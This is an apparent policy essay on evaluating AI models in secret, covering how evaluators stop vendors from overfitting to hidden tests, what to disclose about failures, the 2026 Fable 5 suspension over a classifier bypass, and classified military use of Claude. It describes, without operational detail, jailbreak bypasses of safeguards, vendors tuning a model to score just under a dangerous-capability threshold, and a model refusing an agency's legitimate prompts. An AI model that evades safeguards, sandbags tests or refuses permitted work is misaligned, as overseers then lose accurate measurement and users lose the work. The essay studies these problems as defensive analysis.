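Under Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, the evaluator announces a new score only when it beats the best announced score by a set margin. Suppose the margin is 5 points. A vendor's first version scores 61.2%, which the evaluator rounds to the nearest 5 and announces as 60%. The second scores 63.9%, less than 5 points above 60%, so the evaluator announces 60% again. The third scores 66.1%, and the evaluator announces 65%.

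The coin-tosser learns very little from this. If the evaluator announces 50% for the first random sheet, another sheet has to score above 55% to change the announcement. There's about a three-in-four chance that none of the other 399 will, in which case the coin-tosser sees "50%" 400 times and can't tell which sheets scored better.

With ordinary scoring, the possible error grows with √(*k*/*n*), so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 makes it ten times as large. Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows no faster than about the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*, so the same increase raises that limit by at most about a quarter.

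The guarantee assumes that the evaluator knows who is submitting. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. A vendor could get extra accounts by submitting through subsidiaries. The Ladder also assumes that every participant wants a high score. In a test for dangerous abilities, a vendor may want a low score, so the evaluator would need to reverse the Ladder and announce only new lows. Otherwise, the vendor could search for a version that scores just below the threshold.

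*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a reusable holdout, which uses two sets of data, one visible to the researcher and one hidden. A program called Thresholdout compares the researcher's result on the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the result from the visible set, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden one. If they differ too much, it returns the hidden result with random noise added and counts this toward a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, the program stops returning results.

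An evaluator could adapt this by giving the vendor a set of harmless practice items. As long as the model's score on the secret questions was close to its practice score, the vendor would learn only that the two were close. Noise could change the result when a score is near the threshold, so the evaluator should base the official decision on the exact score and add noise only to what it tells the vendor.

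The reusable holdout can handle only a limited number of misleading results, which grows with the square of the number of hidden items, according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018). That is enough for a vendor with a few dozen versions, but an automated search could exceed that limit. Neither method helps if someone leaks the items.

### Working rules for a test in regular use

The simplest protection is to limit how many versions each vendor can have scored. The limit should be set before testing starts, cover the vendor and its subsidiaries together, and be lower for smaller tests. ARC Prize tells vendors that its evaluations are "not a development tool" and that they shouldn't expect repeated rounds of feedback. NIST's limit of one face-recognition program every four months has a similar effect. Such limits also prevent honest vendors from finding out whether each small change helped.

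The evaluator should also report scores in broad bands or use something like the Ladder. The limit on submissions is still needed, because even pass/fail results, if repeated, reveal something about the items. With either method, a vendor may not learn that its model has improved by two points.

Rotating the items makes earlier scores less useful for cheating. ARC Prize releases a new version of its test roughly every year, and an evaluator with a large pool could use a different random selection each time. To keep scores comparable, some items have to appear in both the old and the new test. These shared items are the most exposed, and if one model has memorised them, the comparison will favour it. The evaluator should replace them gradually and test a few older models on each new selection to measure its difficulty. The vendor sees only its new score, so it can't tell whether the model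 got worse or the items got harder.

Evaluators need to retire exposed items, preferably under rules written in advance. They might drop an item when its answer becomes public, or after sending it to a vendor's servers a certain number of times. They can also keep a reserve of unused items to detect when a whole set has leaked. If a model does much better on the used items than on equally hard reserve items, the used ones have probably leaked. Zhang and colleagues kept back a small number of problems that had passed every quality check and never sent them to a vendor. ARC Prize watches for a shrinking gap between public and semi-private scores, which can mean that the semi-private tasks are becoming as exposed as the public ones.

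Zhang and colleagues also promised to publish their whole set by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Publishing retired items lets vendors see what their older models got wrong. Dangerous items can't be published even after they are retired, so a vendor might never see the task its model failed.

Finally, the evaluator should keep a log of every person and model that has seen each item, and when. The people include item writers, reviewers, contractors and anyone who paid for the test. The log should also record which servers and tools were involved. ARC Prize, for example, turns off web search during its tests because a model's search query could put a private task on the internet. The log lets the evaluator retire only the affected items after a leak and keep people who have read test items away from training. This restriction can make the vendor's work harder,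 because a cleared engineer who reads an item to understand a failure may then be unable to work on the fix.

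## Telling the vendor enough to fix a failure it cannot see

A vendor whose model fails a secret test has to fix it without most of the evidence engineers normally use. If an agency rejects the model because it sorts intercepted messages badly, the vendor has to make it more capable. If the model fails a test for dangerous abilities, the vendor usually has to fix the safeguards, because it wants to keep the model's general programming skill and can't easily remove the hacking skill that comes with it.

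### What an engineer needs

To repair a model, an engineer needs the inputs on which it failed. The last question is rarely enough, because the model's answer also depends on its standing instructions, the earlier conversation, the files it has read and the tools it can use. The engineer needs all of these, along with the exact version of the model and its outputs, which show whether it gave away a complete attack or only a paragraph from a textbook.

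The engineer also has to know what the model should have done. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), a proposal for reporting problems in AI models, defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Under that definition, the same answer can be a flaw in one product but not in another. For example, a bank's security testers want a model to write code that exploits a software bug, but the vendor of a public chatbot may have promised to block such code.

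Models answer partly at random, so one good answer on a retest proves little. If a safeguard fails 2% of the time on an input, someone who tries that input 20 times has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing no failure. A useful report therefore includes how often the failure occurred, and the evaluator should be ready to rerun the secret items on the repaired model.

If the vendor is told only that the model didn't pass, it can delay the release and have its own staff attack the model, but if they find a weakness, they won't know whether it's the one the evaluator found. It can also block the whole subject. Anthropic did something like this by choice in biology, where it launched its Fable 5 model with a very broad classifier (a smaller AI system that checks conversations and blocks those that look dangerous). Over the following weeks, with advice from a range of experts, it rewrote the classifier's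 rules in detail to let harmless questions through. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A vendor responding to an unexplained verdict may be unable to narrow its block later, because it doesn't know which part of the block satisfied the evaluator.

### The ladder of disclosure

The evaluator can choose among several levels of detail between a bare verdict and the full item. Executive Order 14409 leaves the choice open, since officials share assessments only "as appropriate". The examples below come from an imaginary test of whether a model's safeguards stop it from helping to attack factory equipment.

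| What the vendor receives | Example | What the vendor can do with it | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "The safeguards did not pass." | Delay the release, block whole subjects, search for weaknesses unaided | That the government tested the model and found a problem |
| Score | "They failed on 18 of 120 items." | Judge the size of the problem and, after a retest, whether a repair helped | Little the first time, but repeated scores let a vendor fit the model to the test |
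| Category of failure | "Most failures came late in long conversations." | Write its own test items of that kind | Which subjects and weaknesses the evaluator looks for |
| Paraphrased example | A summary of one item, without the names of the equipment or software | Try to reconstruct the failure | Possibly the target, if an expert can guess the missing names |
| Unclassified equivalent | A harmless item that makes the same safeguard fail in the same way | Reproduce the failure, find its cause and test repairs with the whole team | A way past the safeguard, until the vendor repairs it |
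| Full item, shown to cleared staff | The original item and the model's answer | Confirm the exact cause | The secret itself, to a few people |

An unclassified equivalent is far more useful to an engineer than a paraphrase, and it may reveal less about the secret. A paraphrase still describes the secret item, with some details missing, while an equivalent can be about a different subject. For example, if a safeguard fails because it no longer takes into account what was said an hour ago, a long conversation on any forbidden subject will expose the weakness, so the evaluator can pick a subject unrelated to the classified item.

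But writing an equivalent takes skill and time. The evaluator has to work out why the safeguard failed, write a harmless item that should fail for the same reason, and run it on the model to check that it does. Sometimes no equivalent exists. For example, if an agency rejects a model because it misidentifies one secret radar, questions about other radars may not show the problem.

Cleared vendor staff can see the full item, but they can't describe it to uncleared colleagues, enter it in the company's bug tracker or copy it into training data. US clearances are also generally limited to citizens, which excludes many AI engineers. A cleared employee may be most useful for confirming that the model fails the same way on the original item and its unclassified equivalent, so that everyone else can work on the equivalent.

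None of this is necessary when the findings aren't classified. Government testers from CAISI and its British counterpart have told Anthropic about specific weaknesses in its classifiers, before and after deployment, and Anthropic's engineers used the findings to strengthen the classifiers.

### Repairing the examples and missing the weakness

A vendor that receives five examples may train its safeguards to catch only those five and close variants. If it then tests the repair on the same examples, the repair will score well, but the weakness will remain for requests phrased differently.

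The evaluator can withhold some of the failures to test whether a repair works beyond the examples the vendor received. Suppose the safeguards failed on 40 items in one category. The evaluator gives the vendor harmless equivalents of 20 and reveals nothing about the other 20. After the repair, it runs all 40 originals. If the safeguards now hold on the first 20 but still fail on 14 of the rest, the vendor has fixed little beyond the examples it received.

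The evaluator should also rerun the old version. It picked these 40 items because the safeguards failed on them, and some of those failures happened by chance. If the safeguards fail half the time on items like these, the old version will fail on only about 10 of the 20 hidden ones in a second run. Without that comparison, the evaluator could conclude that a repair worked when it had no effect.

A frightened vendor can overcorrect and block many harmless requests. The retest therefore needs to include harmless requests, preferably ones that closely resemble the dangerous ones, so that the evaluator can count how many the new safeguards wrongly block.

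### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic had to respond to an undisclosed official finding that came with almost no details. The finding is not known to have come from the classified benchmark, which the agencies had until 1 August to build.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Late on Friday 12 June, Kahn (2026) reported, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Taken literally, the order also denied some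 of Anthropic's engineers access to the model they might have had to repair.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". The government had given only verbal evidence that someone could get round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic then reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. On the ladder, Anthropic had a verdict and a vague category, so it had to work out for itself which failure the government meant.

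The report came from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could write the same exploit code. It concluded that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work, which the safeguards block as a precaution.

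The government has said much less. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". In his letter, he wrote that work on the models' risks had "yielded significant progress", according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), which adds that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that people would soon break through to the model's more dangerous abilities. That belief would have given them a reason to act even though this bypass had exposed nothing new.

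The two sides seem to have disagreed about the expected behaviour more than about the facts. Anthropic later published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. It puts finding vulnerabilities that other models can find in a low-risk group, much of which the classifiers block only as a precaution, and developing exploits in a high-risk group that Anthropic expects them to block. By that list, the one exploit in Amazon's report looks like a real failure of the safeguards, though apparently a minor one, since older models could do the same. An evaluator that had sent the failing item, the output and the rule it thought the model had broken might have settled this in days.

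After receiving the report, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique "in over 99% of cases". CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%, but that number isn't in Anthropic's text. Lutnick's post on X and the parts of his letters quoted in the press don't include a block rate. The difference between 99% and 99.9% matters if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 has a 63% chance of at least one success when 1% get through, and about a 10% chance when 0.1% do. Anthropic says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and it monitors for repeated attempts.

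CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards, which is the right comparison. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong", but only Anthropic, the company being tested, has reported that opinion, and it comes without figures. The 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it can't show whether Anthropic fixed the weakness or only that example of it. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

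The suspension ended on 30 June, after 18 days. Lutnick wrote on X that the department had "worked closely with Anthropic to analyze and approve Fable 5". Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter of the same date in which he told the company it no longer needed a licence to export the models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but wrote in a LinkedIn post, which CyberScoop quoted, that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

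Anthropic has since drafted a scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, for describing how serious a bypass is. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and depends on four things:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could discover it

If the bypass adds nothing to existing tools, the score is 0 regardless of the other answers. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. Tricking a model into finding the flaw that month would have scored well above 0, but doing so today would score 0 because every security scanner can find it.

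An evaluator could send a vendor four such scores without revealing the bypass, and the vendor would at least know how urgently to act. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score at or near the bottom of the scale. But Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, and a government could reasonably give more weight to a minor bypass as a sign that more serious ones will follow.

Anthropic also promised to tell the government quickly about serious bypasses and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. These promises don't oblige the government to give details with its next finding. Outside researchers may be a better source of detail, because they can usually send the input that caused the failure. Anthropic has opened a programme for such reports on HackerOne, a website where people report security flaws. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to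 Fix It* argues that all the leading developers need effective channels for these reports.

### A nuclear classifier built from shareable hints

A collaboration between Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, produced a way to repair safeguards while keeping the underlying knowledge secret. The NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

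Each side had something it couldn't show the other. NNSA knew which technical details would help someone build a bomb, but much of that knowledge is classified. Anthropic had real conversations in which people might ask for such details, but had to protect its users' privacy. Anthropic describes how they got round this:

1. NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment.
2. They used what they learned to write a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about power, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it.
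3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some worrying and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them.
5. NNSA checked the results against the expected labels. Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

The indicators described the category to Anthropic in detail, and the synthetic prompts served as unclassified equivalents. Neither required Anthropic to see weapons secrets or NNSA to read users' messages.

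When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it reported that the system had caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. Since there were no false alarms, the 3.8% of all prompts that the classifier mislabelled must be the 5.2% of worrying prompts that it missed. About 73% of the prompts were therefore worrying. If the figures come from about 300 prompts, about 220 were worrying and the classifier missed about 11 of them. Only about 80 were harmless.

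Eighty harmless prompts are a small sample for a claim of no false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts would have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 80. Real conversations about nuclear subjects are also overwhelmingly harmless. If there were 1,000 harmless conversations for each dangerous one, a false alarm rate of 1% would produce ten false alarms for every dangerous conversation.

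The classifier raised some false alarms once it was running on real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged dangerous-looking requests from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running, so it could catch at least some prompts that weren't in its test.

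The classifier and its test prompts were both based on what NNSA chose to share, so anything missing from the indicators could also have been missing from the test. Anthropic doesn't mention a final check on questions that NNSA had not shared. NNSA could run the classifier on such questions in its own secure rooms and send back only a percentage and perhaps a revised indicator.

### What the makers of explosives detectors lacked

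Vendors of airport baggage scanners know the requirement but don't have enough examples to work with. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) certifies the machines that screen checked bags for bombs. The types of explosive the machines must detect, their physical characteristics and the minimum amounts are classified. A terrorist who knew the minimum amount could avoid detection by packing less.

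The vendors did get some information. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined a purchase of 260 machines worth an estimated $256 million in *Aviation Security* (2011). It reports that TSA shared drafts of the detection requirements and held a separate classified meeting with each interested vendor. Before the official certification test, a government laboratory ran a practice test and told each vendor which explosives its machine detected well or badly, so that the vendor could adjust its software. A vendor of AI safeguards would benefit from the same arrangement, with a practice round on one set of secret items and the official test on another.

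The vendors lacked data. To write software that recognises an explosive, they needed scans of it, preferably taken on their own machines and at the full weight specified in the requirements. In the past, four of the six vendors had been able to collect some of this data themselves. But some of the explosives in the new requirements were too unstable for the vendors to handle safely, so all six depended on the government for data.

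The government's laboratories struggled with the same materials. As a stopgap, TSA gave the vendors scans of very small, safer samples. Five of the six vendors said the scans were of limited use, and one said there were too many unknowns to develop its software from them. TSA had started the purchase while it was still collecting the data, and doing both at once delayed the contracts by at least seven months.

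The shortage came mostly from danger and less from secrecy. But a vendor that can't have a classified item is in much the same position as one that can't safely handle an explosive. Like a paraphrased example, the small samples show an engineer roughly what to look for but can't be used to test whether the software finds it. In the 1990s, the builders of the Navy's A-12 attack aircraft made a related complaint in court, that the government had withheld secret knowledge they needed.

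Poor communication made the shortage worse. Five of the six vendors complained about slow answers or late notice of schedule changes. One question took several months to answer, and four vendors said some of their questions got no answer. One company spent extra money preparing for the practice test without all the data, then learned a week before the deadline that TSA had postponed it. TSA officials thought the vendors should have realised there would be a delay, but agreed that a revised schedule would have helped. TSA could have sent one without revealing anything about explosives.

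Even a certified fix has no effect until someone activates it. In January 2011, some of TSA's machines still met only a 1998 standard for detecting explosives, partly because the agency hadn't activated newer software that was already installed.

### When the tester could also exploit the flaw

An evaluator may have a reason not to tell the vendor about a flaw. If the NSA found a way to make a popular AI assistant reveal its users' files, it could protect all those users by telling the vendor, or stay silent and use the flaw to spy on foreign users. Nobody has shown that the NSA has withheld such a flaw from an AI company. But its director sets the threshold in the US testing programme, so the agency helps decide what vendors learn even though it might gain from withholding it.

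Governments have long faced this conflict with ordinary software. A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. An intelligence agency that finds one can use it to break into computers for as long as it stays unknown. According to Third Way, a think tank, the US government created the Vulnerabilities Equities Process in 2010 so that several agencies could decide together whether to tell the vendor. In *After the Flood*, Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026) recall that the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted the vendors to know.

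The charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (November 2017), favours disclosing a flaw unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using it. The agencies weigh four groups of criteria. The defensive criteria are how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and whether the vendor can fix it and users will install the fix. The agencies weigh these against the flaw's value for intelligence, police work or military operations, and consider whether other methods could achieve the same result. They also consider the harm to relations with industry if people learned that the government had known about the flaw, and the effect on other countries.

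The charter appeared after the NSA lost control of EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The agency had reportedly used the tool for more than five years. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, reportedly after the agency learned that someone had stolen the tool and warned the company. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. Many computers still lacked the fix when the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks used the same flaw to spread around the world in May and June. The Washington Times (2017) linked the charter's release to concern about classified hacking tools that the government had lost. A classified collection of ways past the safeguards of every leading AI model would be just as tempting to steal.

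Whether the process covers AI models depends on what the evaluator has found. The charter applies to newly discovered flaws in "information systems and technologies", which clearly include a flaw that a model discovers in ordinary software during a test and a bug in the software that runs the model. A way of talking the model out of its safeguards is harder to classify. It fits the charter's broad definition of a vulnerability because it is a weakness in a system's controls, but the charter excludes the misuse of a product's available features, and an official could argue that typing an unusual request is such misuse. The model's own skill at hacking isn't a vulnerability in any ordinary sense, so the process probably doesn't cover an evaluator's finding that a model is too capable.

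If the criteria did apply to bypasses, they would usually favour telling the vendor. Hundreds of millions of people use the leading models, and outside researchers keep finding ways past their safeguards, so an agency can't expect to remain the only one that knows about a bypass. A vendor that runs a model on its own servers can also fix it for every user at once, which Microsoft couldn't do with Windows.

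Some weaknesses can't be repaired, though. Security researchers normally tell the vendor about a flaw before the public, to allow time for a fix. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), which draws on a workshop of experts, argues that this delay in telling the public is hard to justify when no fix is coming. One participant suggested telling users about such weaknesses so they could protect themselves. In a secret evaluation, this might mean warning customers about the category of failure while keeping the test item the model failed classified.

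Even the existing process has gaps. In 2017, Dark Reading quoted a critic named Crocker, who objected that flaws the government learns about under nondisclosure agreements can escape review. Such agreements are reportedly common. If an evaluator bought a hacking technique from a contractor for a test, the contractor's terms might prevent the evaluator from telling the model's vendor how the technique worked.

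AI is also increasing the number of flaws the process must handle, and Healey and Daniel argue that the process needs to change. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws from government and industry and coordinates repairs. It could pass on flaws that models discover during secret tests, but it doesn't order companies to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the administration hadn't said which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

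For flaws in the models themselves, the government could adopt the charter's presumption of disclosure. Officials who would not use the flaw would decide by a deadline what to tell the vendor. An agency wanting to keep a bypass for its own use would have to make its case to them and leave a written record.

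## When the model's use is classified as well

A vendor can fix only the failures it knows about, and many failures appear only after testing, when people use the model for real work. If that work is classified, the vendor may never learn of them.

### What vendors learn from ordinary use

When a vendor runs a model on its own servers, customers complain directly to the vendor. If the contract allows it, the vendor can keep logs of what the customer typed and which files the model read. Automatic monitors flag possible abuse. The vendor can also send an update to 1% of customers first, compare their complaints with everyone else's, and withdraw the update if it has made things worse.

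Anthropic gets almost none of this from the Pentagon's classified networks. The details appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in Anthropic's lawsuit over the government's ban on its products. Once a model is in place, Anthropic can't read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov, its version for national security users, has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic supplied this evidence to show how little control it had, but the government didn't rebut it.

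In February, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) quoted a source who doubted Anthropic's claim that it could see enough of the Pentagon's operations to be comfortable with every use of its model. By April, the company was telling an appeals court that it had no visibility after deployment, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Agencies may have told the company what they planned to do with Claude, but that would not have let it see Claude's answers.

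Agencies do pass on some feedback. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) says the company built Claude Gov on direct feedback from security agencies, which wanted better handling of classified information, stronger skills in certain languages and better analysis of cybersecurity data. An agency can ask for features like these without describing an operation. The complaint also says that government customers had only ever given Anthropic positive feedback about Claude's abilities. Analysts had been using Claude for over a year by then and must have seen it make mistakes, so the lack of criticism probably reflects what agencies pass on more than how well the model did.

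### One mistake on two networks

A model summarising twenty reports about a port might treat two ships with similar names as one. The error is the same whether the model's user is a clerk at an insurance company or an intelligence analyst.

| Step | Insurance company | Classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the mistake | The clerk compares the summary with the reports | The analyst does the same, if there is time |
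| Report it | The clerk sends the vendor the conversation | The analyst tells a supervisor or the contractor that runs the platform, but the conversation can't leave the network |
| Reproduce it | Engineers rerun the prompt with the same files | The vendor has neither the prompt nor the files |
| See how common it is | The vendor searches its logs for similar cases | Only the agency can search, and one office may not be allowed to see another's work |
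| Repair it | Engineers train the model on similar examples and retry the original | Engineers work from a description, if they get one |
| Release the repair | A few customers get it first, then everyone | Cloud providers and the Pentagon test the new model before approving it |
| Check that it worked | The vendor watches for new complaints | The vendor waits to hear from the agency |

When a model's use is classified, reporting fails at the point where the report should leave the network. What happens next depends on what the agency chooses to send, and even the agency may not have the evidence. According to German, secure systems often erase questions and answers at the end of a session, which stops secrets from building up in the model's memory but also destroys the record of what went wrong.

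The ordinary way of fixing problems worked in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude. The model refused some of the agency's prompts, and when Anthropic found out, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work. The Pentagon later cited the episode against Anthropic, but the judge found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the matter. A refusal is easy to notice, though, because the user gets no answer, while anyone could miss that a fluent summary leaves out one ship.

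### Claude, Maven and the Minab school

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis company, according to the same court's earlier *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Palantir and Amazon Web Services ran the secure software and servers. A wrong answer could therefore come from Claude, Palantir's software, the agency's data or the way someone asked the question. Somebody has to identify the cause before any supplier can fix it.

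The best-known use is in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which US Central Command used in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports remarks by the Pentagon's AI chief that Maven also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and suggested how to attack. *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI tools in Maven help generate "points of interest" and speed up decisions. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by 6 April.

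One strike on the first day hit an elementary school in Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The Pentagon had still published no findings by late October. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the site of the school. Egypt Independent reports that, according to lawmakers, the general leading the inquiry submitted a first version of the report in April and Central Command has held it since. Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings in July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

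The public knows about the inquiry only through leaks. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the review who blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter, summarises that report, but its headline overstates the finding, since AI was only one of the four causes the officials gave. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, and The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying it as a school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relays the opposite view from its own sources. These accounts may conflict less than they appear to, since people decide how far to rely on a machine and whether to update its data.

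Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role Claude or any other AI had played. He also said that the company's principle, that a human makes the final decision, "was obeyed here". The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) points out that he could hardly know this without knowing what role AI had played. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was an opinion rather than a finding. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

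Nobody has publicly established that Claude helped to select the school. The OECD lists the strike in its public register of AI incidents, but *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (OECD, 2026) relies on press reports and notes that it is uncertain how the military used Claude. More than three months after the strike, the head of Anthropic knew only what the press had reported. If Claude did contribute, its engineers had no information they could use to stop the next version from doing the same.

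### What the classified contracts allow

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) complains that the department has released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". What is known about the terms comes from the companies and from leaks.

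OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it runs the model only in the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards, and runs and updates its own classifiers. Cleared OpenAI engineers work with the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". This would restore much of the vendor's ability to find and fix failures, because someone from OpenAI could see a failure where it happened and the company could at least adjust its classifiers.

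But the contract clauses OpenAI quotes are about permitted uses. OpenAI describes the arrangements for staff and classifiers only in its own summary, without specifying which conversations the staff may read or whether agencies have to report mistakes. In a memo to his employees, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". He was hardly neutral, because his company had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, but outsiders can't check which of them is right.

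Google's terms are less certain. The Information reported that Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request and has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Reuters could not verify this, but Fortune (2026) reported that a Google DeepMind researcher who had tried to prevent the deal described it similarly. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) calls the contract more permissive than OpenAI's.

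If the reports are right, Google will hear about one kind of failure, its model refusing something the military wants. The reported terms don't mention wrong answers. Vendors will probably hear about refusals under almost any contract, because refusals get in a commander's way. But if nobody traces a confident mistake back to the model, nobody has a reason to contact the vendor about it.

### Why the Pentagon keeps vendors at a distance

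The Pentagon has good reasons to hide its prompts. The prompts show what commanders are looking for and what they don't know, and a company that stored them would be an obvious target for spies. Even a vendor's cleared employees would have no need to know most of what the prompts contained.

Officials also fear that a developer could interfere with military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company could disable or alter its model during an operation. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to the company's limits on lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A government lawyer told the court that Anthropic might "manipulate the software" if it disliked what the military was doing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s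 punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*.

In August the judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding it undisputed that the company has no such access. A deployed Claude model stays the same until someone replaces it, which protects the military from sabotage but rules out quick repairs. Under OpenAI's arrangement, the company can update its classifiers, which allows quick repairs but requires the Pentagon to trust it not to abuse that access.

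The Pentagon also wants several suppliers. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Michael called it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Using several is sensible, but an office that can switch to another company's model when one fails has less reason to report the failure.

Michael's memo justifying the action against Anthropic may also have discouraged vendors from asking how their models performed. In it, he complained that the company's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active operations. He later explained that he meant a comment by one unnamed executive to a software supplier. The government's records don't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence or about the law, and Michael named no step that Anthropic took to stop the use.

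None of these reasons justifies withholding the bare fact that a model confuses ships with similar names.

### How well public tests predict hidden work

A vendor that can't see the work its model is used for can test the model on something similar. The NSA has been using Anthropic's Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to see whether it can find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to New York Times reporting that DiMolfetta cites. The obvious stand-in for this work is a set of public hacking challenges, like those on which CAISI compared GPT-5.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But an intruder in a foreign network has to stay unnoticed and can't be sure that there is a way in, whereas every challenge in such a set has a known solution and usually no defender is watching.

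Private code is a stand-in for the government's own software. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.1 on public tasks and slightly lower on companies' private code. Both differences could be due to chance, but an agency choosing a model for its own code by score alone would have picked GPT-5 based on the public tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 based on the private code.

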